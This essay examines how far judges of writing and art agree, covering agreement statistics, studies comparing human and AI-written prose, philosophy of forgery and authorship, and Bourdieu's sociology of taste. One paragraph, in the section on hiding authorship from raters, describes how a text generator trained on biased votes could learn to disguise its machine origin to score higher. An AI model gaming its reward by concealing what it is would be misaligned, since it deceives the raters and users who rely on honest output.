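A careless judge and a judge with unusual taste both reduce agreement within a panel. Counting how often two judges give the same answer is a misleading way to measure disagreement, because they will sometimes agree by luck.

### Correcting for luck

Suppose two editors read 100 pairs of stories, each with one ornate and one plain story. Each editor picks the ornate story 60 times, and they make the same choice for 70 pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked the ornate story in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and the plain one in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would have agreed on 52% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement goes beyond that, as a share of how far it could go:

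κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 when editors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. If each editor had instead picked the ornate story 90 times and they had agreed on 84 pairs, their raw agreement would be higher. But chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be 0.11.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, the editors disagree on 30% of pairs and would disagree on about 48% by chance, so alpha is also about 0.38. Alpha is useful for scores because it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

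### Designers judging designs

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professionals judge landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos made by AI models. The benchmark doesn't cover prose. For each prompt, evaluators compared four models' outputs in pairs, then scored each output for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. All five authors are affiliated with Contra, which runs a marketplace for freelance creatives, and the evaluators came from its network.

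Evaluators agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal, though the paper gives no coefficients for the separate criteria. It reports agreement at each stage of work as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the outputs identically. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.436 for mockups and 0.549 for final refinements. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293 and then rose to 0.333. Five judges who ranked at random would average a W of 0.2, so these figures make agreement look higher than it was. A W of 0.293 means that two judges' rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.12.

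Agreement probably differed between advertising images and landing pages because of what was left to judge in each. In the last stage, about 34% of comments on the images mentioned typography, up from 3% in the first, and legibility is easy to check. All four models were producing working landing pages by the last stage, so evaluators increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

One evaluator called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues say that such disagreement reflects real differences in taste, not measurement error. This may be true, but they can't rule out error because they didn't ask anyone to judge the same output twice. Their data would allow a weaker check, since each evaluator compared all six pairs among four outputs, and someone choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking only 37.5%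 of the time. Counting inconsistent rankings would show how many evaluators were close to guessing. Contra also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that professionals' individual tastes are valuable.

### Plot, pacing, arguments and jokes

For *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher and colleagues collected published figures on how well people agree about many kinds of writing. A language model searched for the studies, and a second pass checked each statistic against the original paper. Some of the results were:

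| Question | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the story pass a test of plot structure? | 3 experts per story, 48 stories | κ = 0.39 |
| Does it pass a test of pacing? | same | κ = 0.39 |
| Does it pass a test of coherence? | same | κ = 0.27 |
| Does it pass a test of theme? | same | κ = 0.66 |
| How good is the argument? | 7 raters | α at most 0.22 |
| How funny is the text? | 20 raters per text, 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 |
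| How original is the joke? | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | κ = 0.19 |
| Does the television scene contain parody? | 3 trained coders | α = 0.82 |

Spangher and colleagues examined 679 criteria that language models can already convey to one another or may learn to. Human agreement was low (a coefficient below 0.4) for 53% of them and high (at least 0.8) for only 4%. But these percentages depend heavily on the study that supplied the story tests, which accounts for 131 of the 357 low results. Many of the other studies measured agreement about a whole joke or manuscript, not about the particular criterion.

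### Why the consensual assessment technique gets higher figures

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique, in which people who know a field rate a set of works for creativity. The judges work independently, use their own understanding of creativity and rate the works relative to one another. Studies using this technique tend to report high agreement. Spangher and colleagues cite one in which ten poets rated 205 poems with a reliability of 0.83, and another in which 13 experts rated students' writing, with correlations between pairs of experts from 0.66 to 0.79.

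The poets' figure is high mainly because it describes the average of ten people's ratings. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, so a second panel of ten would probably produce similar averages even if any two poets often disagreed. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of ten poets' judgments had a reliability of 0.83, which implies about 0.33 for a single poet, roughly the same as for one expert on the story tests. Spangher and colleagues also cite a study of sarcasm in synthetic speech, where reliability was 0.15 for a single listener and 0.92 for the average of 66.

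The range of quality in students' writing might explain the correlations between individual experts' scores, which averaging can't. Suppose each score is the work's shared standing plus a personal deviation, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 1. If the standings have a standard deviation of 2, the expected correlation between two judges is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If an editor has already removed the weak works and the standings' standard deviation is only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, although the judges haven't changed. A class's work probably varies more in quality than a shortlist does.

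The landing pages may show the same effect. At the first stage, evaluators agreed moderately on how the four models ranked, but when each model's pages were analyzed separately, alpha was between −0.06 and 0.08. Pages by the same model probably differed less in quality than pages by different models. A wide range of quality doesn't guarantee agreement, however. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), the source of the story tests, included stories from both *The New Yorker* and language models, and the experts still agreed poorly about coherence.

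Agreement also depends on what judges are asked. If one judge gives every story two points less than a colleague does, their scores still correlate perfectly. But if they have to pass or fail each story, the stricter judge will fail some that the other passes, and kappa counts those as disagreements. Judges also agree more about what a work contains than about how good it is, as the figures for parody and funniness suggest. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), two readers compared human and machine translations of an excerpt from each of 15 books. They preferred the same version for only 6 of the books, but agreed more often on clear preferences about particular passages.

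### Trained writers and other readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same pairs of excerpts to 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 other readers with college degrees. In each pair, a person wrote one excerpt and an AI model wrote the other, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers didn't know which was which. Three of the trained writers and about 20 of the general readers judged each pair.

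Trained writers agreed with one another more than general readers did about which excerpt was better written, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. A kappa of 0.08 here means that two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, when chance alone would give 51%. The trained writers preferred the human excerpt nearly three-quarters of the time, while the general readers preferred the AI excerpt slightly more often than the human one.

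The trained writers' agreement did not depend on a shared dislike of obvious AI prose. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on the complete works of each of 30 authors, a detector flagged 3% of the AI excerpts instead of 97%. The trained writers then preferred the AI excerpts by about 58% to 42%, and their kappa rose to 0.67. Part of the rise comes from kappa's correction for chance agreement, which is smaller when choices are more evenly split, but their raw agreement also rose, from roughly 77% to 84%. Neither the human nor the AI excerpts won consistently, so the writers must have been responding to something else in the text.

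It is less clear that the experts were responding to quality. They came from similar programmes and had written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts often praised or criticized the same trait, and two singled out the same image of an enamel-blue pot. A lay judge complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The two experts may have noticed a merit that others missed, or they may have learned in similar classes to admire such images.

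Low agreement in a mixed panel can also hide two groups with consistent tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two types of reader. One, mostly lay, gave weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The other, mostly expert, cared more about themes, expressive style and the emotional course of a story.

### Sixty readers

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied how individual readers differ. Sixty readers each chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and AI-written texts. Three readers judged each set of pairs. Their average kappa was 0.14, which means two readers agreed on about 57% of pairs if their choices were evenly split. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the sets.

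Chung and colleagues then trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. These models were right 75.8% of the time, while a model of the majority's choices was right 67.7% of the time. This suggests that readers have stable tastes that differ from the majority's.

The two figures aren't comparable because Chung and colleagues tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best result, which raises scores more on small tests. A model that guessed afresh each round would have an average best score of about 74% on a test of ten pairs, but only about 55% on the majority model's test of 200 pairs. Real models don't guess afresh each round, so the effect was probably smaller, but it favoured the individual models. A simpler method without this problem still predicted readers' choices better than language models shown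 five examples, which were right about 55% of the time. So the readers probably had some stable taste of their own, though we can't tell how much.

### What agreement can't show

Competent people disagree about facts when they miss things, so a kappa of 0.14 does not show that there is no fact about which passage is better. In one study that Spangher and colleagues cite, 203 peer reviewers read a manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% failed to notice that its conclusions were unsupported.

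Suppose one story in each pair really is better, and each reader independently has a 60% chance of recognizing it. Two readers will then agree on 52% of pairs, and kappa will be only 0.04. But the majority of 101 such readers would pick the better story in about 98% of pairs. Individual readers can therefore agree little even when one story is better and a large panel could identify it, provided the readers' errors are independent.

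High agreement among judges doesn't prove that there is a fact about quality. Examiners who have all learned to deduct marks for split infinitives will agree almost perfectly about which essays to mark down, even if split infinitives do no harm. Judges of fiction may similarly share an education or the habits of a social class, and adding more judges with the same background wouldn't reveal whether that background explains their agreement.

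Asking readers for the same judgments twice can expose careless raters and show how much of a panel's disagreement is noise. If noise were the only cause, two readers would agree with each other about as often as each agreed with their own earlier choices. Suppose readers agree with one another on 57% of pairs and, a month later, when they have forgotten most of the texts, repeat 90% of their own choices. Most of the disagreement would then come from stable differences between them. If they repeated only 57%, noise could explain nearly all of it. But a stable difference can come from a repeated mistake, such as never noticing the second mug in the plain story, so a note about the mugs would still be useful.

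To tell whether judges agree because of a fact about quality or because of shared training, we would need judges from traditions that have had little contact. For example, painters trained in Persian miniature and painters trained in Japanese ink wash could rank carvings from a third culture that neither group had studied. If they agreed, a common education would be an unlikely explanation. They might agree only because humans like symmetry or fine detail, but on a response-dependent view, that liking could be part of what makes the carvings good. Disagreement would show less, since Hume would say that neither group had enough practice with carvings. Traditions this independent are also hard to find now that critics in most countries have seen many of the same works.

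A more practical test would be to randomly assign beginners to a teacher who loves ornament or one who loves restraint, then have both groups judge new stories. High agreement within a group would be weak evidence about quality if its members had simply adopted their teacher's preferences. But if the two groups came to agree more with each other despite their teachers, practice would probably be helping them notice the same things.

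## Forgery, authorship and judging a work by its origin

Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't tell the readers in their study which excerpts an AI model had written. This was a sensible precaution if the quality of a passage doesn't depend on who wrote it, but if it does, the readers lacked information they needed. Philosophers have debated this question mostly by discussing forged paintings.

The usual example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who thought critics had failed to recognize his genius. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it, and then tell the world who had painted it. He used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would stick in the paint, ground his own lapis lazuli, and worked out how to crack the surface convincingly. In 1937, a museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*,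 and the art historian Abraham Bredius called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". The picture made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more. One of his forgeries reached Hermann Göring, and after the war the Dutch authorities tried van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He then confessed to the forgeries, and although some critics refused to believe him, later tests on the lead and radium in the pigment confirmed his story.

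The confession didn't change the painting itself, so if *Emmaus* was a great picture in 1937, it is hard to see how it could have become a worse one.

### If only appearances count

The novelist Arthur Koestler and the philosopher Alfred Lessing concluded that a picture's origin is no part of its aesthetic merit. Koestler thought that anyone who prefers an original to a copy they can't tell from it is confused at best and a snob at worst.

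Lessing still thought something was wrong with van Meegeren's pictures. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, explains that Lessing separated aesthetic value from artistic integrity, which a work lacks if its style doesn't belong to the time when the artist made it. Vermeer's style was new in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren added nothing to it in the twentieth. Irvin gives two good objections. If Georges Braque had sold his own cubist paintings as Picassos, they would have been forgeries in an up-to-date style. And some contemporary artists openly borrow old styles to comment on the history of art, which isn't forgery.

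Lessing's main claim is more plausible for texts than for paintings. A copy of *Emmaus* may differ from the original in ways too slight to notice, but an accurate copy of the plain story about the dead father's house is the same story. A forger could fake the manuscript or a signed first edition, or put a famous name on a new story, but on Lessing's view a reader who has the words has everything that matters aesthetically. As with Danto's red canvases, supervenience doesn't settle the question.

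Most people seem to agree that the same notes make the same piece of music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Elzė Mikalonytė and Vilius Dranseika, who asked about cases such as two composers independently writing identical scores. Participants relied mostly on the sound to decide whether two performances were of the same work, though the composer's identity also had some influence. But even if two composers write the same work, they could deserve different amounts of credit for it.

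### Goodman and learning to see

In 1968, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that an original and a copy already differ aesthetically for you, even if you need a laboratory report to tell which is which. He thought the report changes how you should look at the pictures, because it gives you a reason to search for differences, and looking now trains you to see ones you can't see yet.

*Art, Authenticity in*, an encyclopedia article, objects that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. Being told that one of two pictures is a forgery gives you a reason to look harder, but it doesn't make either picture more beautiful. Irvin points out that Goodman denied arguing that forgeries are worse.

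Irvin thinks his argument reveals a different kind of harm, because people learn to see badly from undetected forgeries. Van Meegeren gave his figures heavy-lidded, sunken eyes that Vermeer never painted. Dutton suggests that each forgery the experts accepted made the next one more believable, so van Meegeren could drift further from Vermeer without anyone noticing. Anyone who studied Vermeer from those pictures was partly studying van Meegeren, and may have misjudged the real Vermeers as a result.

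Goodman's argument doesn't apply to two copies of the same text, because a reader who compares them letter by letter will never find a difference. It does apply to different texts with different origins. A reader who knows which of 50 stories came from a model may begin to notice habits that the model's stories share, such as describing silence as if it were a liquid, but noticing these habits doesn't show that they are faults.

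### Dutton and the performance

Dutton thinks every work of art is partly a performance, even a painting. In his example, Smith is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* until he learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and an engineer sped it up. He loses his enthusiasm, though the sounds haven't changed. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring what he took to be the pianist's own achievement.

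On this account, a forgery misrepresents an achievement. So does a pianist who announces an improvisation but plays their own piece, prepared in advance. Attributing a work to the wrong person may matter much less. Dutton says some decent stanzas attributed to Keats wouldn't need radical reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them, because the achievement would be about the same.

To judge an achievement, we have to know what the task was. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonize. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, and Filippino Lippi covered the robe with it. Viewers who don't know the rule can enjoy the colours, but they don't see that the painters were solving a problem.

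Irvin doubts that overcoming an obstacle makes a work better. She imagines a painter who is losing her sight and works through a small magnifying glass, so she can never see the whole canvas in detail at once. If two parts of the picture don't match in style, her eyesight explains the flaw but doesn't remove it. Dutton could reply that her failing eyesight was particular to her, unlike the rule about robes, which belonged to the art. That distinction is fair, but it means that difficulty alone doesn't add to a work's merit.

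Dutton's view applies to texts more easily than Goodman's does, because two people can do different things by producing the same words. A writer might spend a month finding a way to reveal the stranger's place in the father's life through a pair of mugs. If a model had instead generated 10,000 stories and an editor had picked out this one, much of the achievement would be the editor's, for recognizing what the mugs revealed.

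The philosopher Kendall Walton, commenting on an early draft of Dutton's article, said that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for God. Like the speeded-up recording, it would be "too easy to be impressive." Many readers might say the same of a story that a model produced in four seconds. That would be a reason to admire the maker less, but not obviously a reason to think less of the story's ending.

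Dutton would say that we can't separate the two. If we learn that a supposed carving is really a natural object, we can still call it graceful, but not witty or economical, because those words imply that somebody made a choice. This is a good point about some words of praise, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that people who think forgery makes no difference to appreciation are attacking the idea of art. For example, a reader can see that the mugs prepare the ending without knowing how they got into the story.

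### Walton and the right category

In Walton's own theory, a work's origin affects its qualities, not only the credit its maker deserves. In *Categories of Art* (1970), he argued that how a work strikes us depends on what kind of thing we perceive it as. A feature is standard for a category if it counts towards belonging to it, contra-standard if it counts against belonging, and variable if it does neither. Flatness is standard for paintings, so we don't find a painting remarkable for being flat.

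Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but has an art form called "guernicas". These all share the shapes and colours of Picasso's *Guernica*, but they are reliefs, some jagged and some gently rolling. Picasso's picture looks violent and dynamic to us. People in that society would take its figures for granted and notice its flatness, so they might find it cold, lifeless or restful. Walton thinks they would be mistaken. He argues that a work has the aesthetic properties people perceive in it when they perceive it in a correct category, and that the correct categories depend partly on history, including what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognized.

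Walton thought the argument would need some modification for literature, because we don't see or hear a novel's wit as we see a painting's colours. In a 2020 symposium introduced by Cavedon-Taylor, *“Categories of Art” at 50*, Stacie Friend proposes that readers can't attend equally to every detail, and that the kind of work they think they are reading directs their attention. One of her examples is a passage in Simon Schama's history *Rough Crossings* that describes from the inside how Granville Sharp's conscience revolted at the American war. We would hardly notice this technique in a novel, but it is unusual enough in a history that a reviewer praised Schama for plunging readers into the action.

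Friend also discusses *Gulliver's Travels*, in which candidates for high office in Lilliput dance on a rope and whoever jumps highest gets the job. Someone who reads the book as fantasy will take this as one more exotic custom, while someone who reads it as satire will also find it a biting description of politics. The words are the same either way, so a reader can know them all and still miss much of what is good about the passage.

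These cases are a serious problem for the view that the text alone is enough. But in each case the reader needs to know what kind of work it is, which often doesn't require knowing the author's name. The text usually gives enough clues, as when a story begins "Once upon a time". Walton agrees that people often perceive a work correctly without looking into its history.

Knowing the category may not help much either. In Cavedon-Taylor's symposium, Madeleine Ransom argues that people learn to perceive a category mainly from many examples of it, and that a biased set of examples will skew their judgments. The lay judge who complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace may have had this problem. Reading 20 pages of Wallace might have helped that judge more than being told that Wallace normally wrote long sentences.

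It is less clear whether "made by an AI" is a category in Walton's sense. He says that people hardly ever perceive a painting *as* a forgery, but that its being a forgery can affect which other categories are correct for it. Something similar may be true of a work's being made by an AI. In a 2025 paper on the image generator AICAN, Savcic argues that its products lack the extrinsic properties that correct categorization requires, so we can't evaluate them as we evaluate human works. If Savcic is right, they may be more like natural objects. Walton accepted that the aesthetic properties of natural objects are relative to whichever category the viewer uses.

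This seems hasty for a story that somebody requested. A person who asks a model for a satire of office politics intends to get a satire, and their society recognizes satire as a category. Those are two of the facts Walton relies on, and they hold even if the model has no intentions. The case is harder if nobody asked for the satire.

### Experiments on originals and copies

*Art and authenticity (2012)* reports five experiments in which the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested why people value originals more than duplicates. The explanations they considered were performance, in roughly Dutton's sense, and contagion, the idea that an object carries something of the person who touched it, as a rock star's old jacket seems to.

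*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they tended to give the paintings similar values. The other half read that the second artist had copied the first painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity can't easily explain the difference.

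In the last experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker worked mostly by hand, and others that machinery did much of the work. People valued the sculpture much more highly if the sculptor had worked by hand, and more so if there was only one copy. The method made far less difference to how they valued the furniture.

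These results show that beliefs about origin affect what people think an artwork is worth. But a participant might think the copy was just as good a picture and still expect it to sell for less. Participants may also have valued the first painting more because another artist's decision to copy it suggested that it was good. The experiments therefore fit Dutton's theory, but they don't show that people think a copy is worse *as art*.

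*The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion, even if it is rooted in magical thinking, doesn't clearly lead people away from correct judgments about art. This question hardly arises for texts, because someone reading a story on a screen isn't touching anything the writer touched. If origin affects judgments of the story, performance is the more likely reason.

### When the label says "AI"

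In a 2022 study, Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer found that people were about as willing to call AI-generated paintings art as human-made ones, but much less willing to call the AI an artist. These views are coherent, since someone can admire a picture while giving the system that made it little credit. The finding also suggests that experimenters who label a work as AI-made should ask about the work and the maker separately.

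Suppose 100 people read the plain story with a person's name on it and give it an average of 7 out of 10, while 100 others read the same story labelled as an AI's and give it 6. The label has lowered the score by a point, but there are several possible reasons:

- The second group expected a poor story, read it carelessly and missed the second mug.
- They used the label as evidence. If most AI stories they had read were dull, this would be a sensible way to guess the quality of a story they hadn't read, but a poor substitute for judging one they had.
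- They noticed everything the first group did, and thought less of the story because nobody had struggled to write it or drawn on a real loss.

The first is plainly a bias. Dutton would call the third a proper response to a fact about achievement. A person who responded this way could say so without embarrassment, but someone who had marked down the prose because of the label would probably not want to admit it.

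An experimenter could separate these reasons by asking narrower questions. Whether the story's ending follows from what came before doesn't depend on who wrote it, so if the label lowers scores on that question, the readers are biased. Origin is relevant to how much skill the maker showed. Words such as "moving" and "sincere" are harder to classify, because some people use them to describe the effect on a reader and others the state of the writer. The experimenter could also reveal the label only after people had finished reading. Then careless reading couldn't explain a drop in the score, though a change of attitude could.

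Prejudice can also raise a critic's rating of a work. Bredius's belief that *Emmaus* was a Vermeer may have led him to see merits that weren't there. Critics who now point to its flaccid hands and inconsistent light may be seeing it more accurately, or they may only be looking for faults because they know it is a forgery. One could test this by showing the painting to people who know Dutch painting but have never heard of van Meegeren, though there may be no such people.

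### Whether to hide the author from raters

If only the text counts, raters should judge it blind, since the author's name can't help and may mislead them. But when a developer collects votes to train a reward model, the two stories being compared often come from the same model, so hiding their origin makes little difference. Hiding it matters when raters compare a person's story with a model's, or one company's model with another's.

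If achievement counts, blind raters lack a relevant fact, but it doesn't follow that developers should train on votes from raters who were told who wrote each story. If those raters mark stories down because a machine wrote them, a reward model given only the prompt and the story will learn to penalize wording typical of the machine's stories. The generator can then score higher by sounding more like a person, without achieving any more. It would be learning to disguise its origin, as van Meegeren did when he painted with badger-hair brushes. A developer who cares about achievement should therefore record it separately from the votes on the text.

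Raters should know a work's category, because they may otherwise mark down a satire for the very thing that makes it good. A developer can tell them what kind of work it is, or show them the prompt, without saying who wrote it. This is close to what Hume meant by freedom from prejudice. If Ransom is right, raters new to a genre should also read some good examples of it first. Hiding the author isn't always possible, since a date or a very distinctive style can reveal who it is.

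On the audience account, whether to tell raters a story's origin depends on what its eventual readers will know. If an app tells its users that a model wrote its stories, blind votes predict the reactions of a different audience, one that doesn't know this. The developer could tell all raters the category, tell only a randomly assigned group the origin, and keep the two groups' votes separate. The blind votes would be the better guide to the prose, while the informed votes would better predict how the app's users will receive it.

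## Taste as social distinction and art as an institution

A story's origin includes the magazine that printed it as well as its author. People may read a story more carefully in a famous literary magazine than they would on a free website, and displaying an object in a gallery can have a similar effect. Some people conclude that editors, curators and professors decide what is good. They often support this with the different claim that these professionals decide what counts as art at all.

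### Deciding what is art

*The Artworld* (Danto, 1964) discusses the plywood boxes that Andy Warhol painted to look like supermarket cartons of Brillo scouring pads. The boxes and the cartons looked much alike, but only Warhol's boxes were art, and Danto thought a theory of art made the difference. He imagines Testadura, a plain-spoken man who sees a bed that Robert Rauschenberg had streaked with paint and thinks its owner was a slob. Testadura has overlooked nothing in the object, but he doesn't know the history and theories of art that Danto called an artworld.

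The philosopher George Dickie gave institutions a larger role. In 1974 he defined a work of art as an artefact on which someone acting for the artworld has conferred "the status of candidate for appreciation" (quoted in *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma*). The people who can confer this status include curators, art writers, collectors, dealers and artists, as Danto explains in *1993 Whitney Biennial*.

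Neither theory implies that these people decide what is good. Danto writes that the Brillo box "may not be good, much less great art." Elbech, in *The Institution of Art*, quotes Dickie as wanting a "value-neutral" definition, because we sometimes speak of bad or worthless art and couldn't do so if all art were good by definition. Similarly, an editor who prints a story may turn a manuscript into literature without improving it.

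The philosopher Richard Wollheim asked whether the people who confer the status of art on an object have reasons for doing so. If they do, those reasons explain why the object is art, and the artworld's approval adds nothing. If they don't, it is hard to see why anyone should care about the status. An obvious reason for a curator to put an object forward for appreciation is that it seems worth appreciating. But then the curator is responding to a quality the object already seems to have, not creating it.

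The philosopher Severin Schroeder finds Dickie's definition provocative because it implies that the ordinary word "art" is not a term of praise. If it is a term of praise, a curator who calls a box art could be mistaken, and it becomes doubtful that institutions decide what is art.

### Cabbages and first communions

Danto noticed that museums and fashion favour some styles over others, but he thought this was of "almost purely sociological interest". The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) made it his subject. He argues in *Distinction* that taste marks people's social class and helps to justify class differences.

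Bourdieu wrote that "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." His term "cultural capital" covers the knowledge and manners that let someone make sense of admired works. Like money, it is unequally distributed and brings advantages to those who have it. He used "habitus" for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions they live in, and that guide their choices in food, furniture and painting without much thought.

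Much of his evidence comes from a survey of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. It included roughly equal numbers of Parisians and provincials, with extra people from the middle and upper classes. Bourdieu left out farmers and farm workers because a trial showed that the questionnaire didn't suit them. One question named 21 subjects and asked whether a photographer was more likely to make a beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly picture of each. These are some of the percentages who answered "beautiful":

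| Highest qualification | People | First communion | Bark of a tree | Butcher's stall | Cabbages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or primary certificate | 314 | 51% | 15.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Baccalauréat | 217 | 19% | 42% | 10.5% | 13% |
| University degree | 182 | 7% | 56% | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| *Agrégation* or *grande école* (the most selective) | 71 | 25.5% | 60.5% | 25.5% | 27% |

Class showed a similar pattern. Among working-class people with little schooling, 88% said a sunset over the sea would make a beautiful photograph, compared with 63% of upper-class people with more schooling. Bourdieu takes such answers to show that educated people reject what everyone likes and claim to find beauty in form, whatever the subject. He thinks the figure for the first communion rose again in the last row because many of the most qualified people held that *anything* could make a beautiful photograph.

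Manual workers interviewed for Bourdieu's research called a photograph of pebbles "a waste of film" and "bourgeois photography". They wanted to know what a picture was for, and almost three-quarters of the judgments Bourdieu collected began with "if", as in "if it's for showing to kids". Their view was close to the audience account. Kant wanted a pleasure free of any such purpose, and Bourdieu replies that this detachment comes most easily to people with comfortable lives.

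The answers about cabbages suggest that schooling mattered more than class. Among people with little schooling, 5% of the working class and 4% of both the middle and upper classes thought cabbages could make a beautiful photograph, though the upper-class group had only 25 people. The more educated respondents may simply be right that cabbages can make a beautiful photograph. Edward Weston took admired photographs of cabbage leaves in the 1930s, and people with more schooling may have seen more photographs like his. The question didn't test whether anyone could tell a good photograph of a cabbage from a bad one.

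### From class to authority

Some people use findings like Bourdieu's to argue that experts have no special insight into quality:

1. Taste varies with schooling and class.
2. The people whose taste counts as expert come mostly from the groups with the most schooling.
3. Their taste brings them status, so they benefit if others accept it as superior, whether or not it is.
4. Social position therefore explains what experts like and why others defer to them, without our having to suppose that they detect quality.
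5. If we don't need quality to explain experts' verdicts, those verdicts are no evidence of it.

On this argument, a critic's authority is like that of a person with the right accent. Bourdieu makes a somewhat weaker claim, that no one can describe educated taste neutrally but that this needn't lead to aesthetic relativism.

The argument goes wrong at step 4, because a skill can be unequally distributed and still be a skill. For centuries, the ability to read Latin was concentrated in families who could pay for lessons, and it raised people's standing. Those facts may explain why a judge quoted Horace in court, but not why the judge's translation was accurate. Bourdieu's own account of art supports this reply. He says that works have a code, and that a person who never learned it feels lost among sounds or colours that seem to have no order. Someone who has learned it can presumably perceive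 things that others can't.

But we can check a translation against the Latin. With a story, as with the wine in Hume's parable, we can check what experts notice but not which work they ought to prefer, and class might explain the preference. So the reply is a better defense of experts' perception than of their rankings.

The history of elite taste gives the experts some further, though weak, support. Bourdieu describes the art historian Michael Baxandall's finding that patrons in fifteenth-century Italy cared how much the colours cost and ranked gold and ultramarine highest. Educated people now ignore the price of ultramarine, but they still admire Piero della Francesca and Filippo Lippi. If two elites with such different habits admired the same painters, the habits of one class can't fully explain that admiration. The evidence is weak because the later elite inherited a collection that the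 earlier one had paid for.

High-status taste has also become less exclusive since Bourdieu's survey. In *Changing Highbrow Taste* (1996), the American sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared surveys from 1982 and 1992. They found that people who liked classical music and opera, whom they called "omnivores", had come to like more kinds of popular music. This counts against a simple version of step 3, in which people gain status by disdaining what the masses enjoy. But breadth can also be a mark of status. The sociologist Bethany Bryson found in the same year that educated Americans disliked fewer kinds of music than others did. The kinds that tolerant listeners still rejected, such as heavy metal and gospel, tended to be those with the least educated fans.

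### Clune's defence of judgment

The literary scholar Michael Clune argues in *A Defense of Judgment* (2021) that professors should say openly which books are worth reading. According to Chicago Review, he opposes "dogmatic equality", which forbids calling one person's taste better than another's. On that view, a professor who tells students to prefer *Madame Bovary* to *The Apprentice* is only dominating them. Clune replies that if no judgment is better than any other, what consumers buy becomes the only standard of value. He bases expert authority on Hume's observation that people can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

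Clune thinks teaching judgment also serves equality, since it gives more people access to what expensive schools already provide. Bourdieu's findings strengthen this point, because children from cultured homes learn the code for interpreting art from their families and keep that advantage over other children if teachers refuse to say what is good.

The reviewer has two good objections. Most literary scholars are interpreters and historians, and someone who can explain a poem may not be able to tell whether it is any good. Professors may also struggle to see the merits of work that breaks with the standard they were trained in. According to PopMatters, Clune addresses a similar worry, that literature courses recycle narrow canons. But his argument shows at most that expert judgment is possible and that teaching can improve it, not that a person with a literature degree has it.

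### Two tests of gatekeepers

In 1975, a freelance writer named Chuck Ross typed out 21 pages of Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps* and sent them to four publishers as his own work. *Steps* had won the National Book Award and sold over 400,000 copies. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History*, all four publishers rejected the submission, including Random House, which had published the book.

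The editors may not have read much of it. Now I Know's *The Surprising Way to Get Rejected*, which dates the test to 1979, describes how Ross had earlier sealed the last few pages of a manuscript of his own, so that editors would have to break the seal to read the ending. Every copy came back rejected, with the seal unbroken. Editors who read this way would never reach the second mug in the plain story, which only matters on the last page.

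We also can't learn much from four rejections without a comparison. Suppose publishers accept 1 in 100 unsolicited manuscripts overall, but 1 in 10 of those as good as *Steps*. All four would still reject it about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The test suggests that a rejection is poor evidence that a book is bad, but it doesn't show that editors can't recognize a good book when they read one to the end.

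Ross's experiment also doesn't show that *Steps* is good. Ross assumed that the award's judges were right and the editors wrong. A sceptic could answer that the editors saw an ordinary text once Kosinski's name was gone, or that they liked it but thought it wouldn't sell. To separate these explanations, somebody could pay editors to read whole manuscripts under unknown names, half of them prize-winning novels and half forgotten ones, and ask about merit and likely sales separately.

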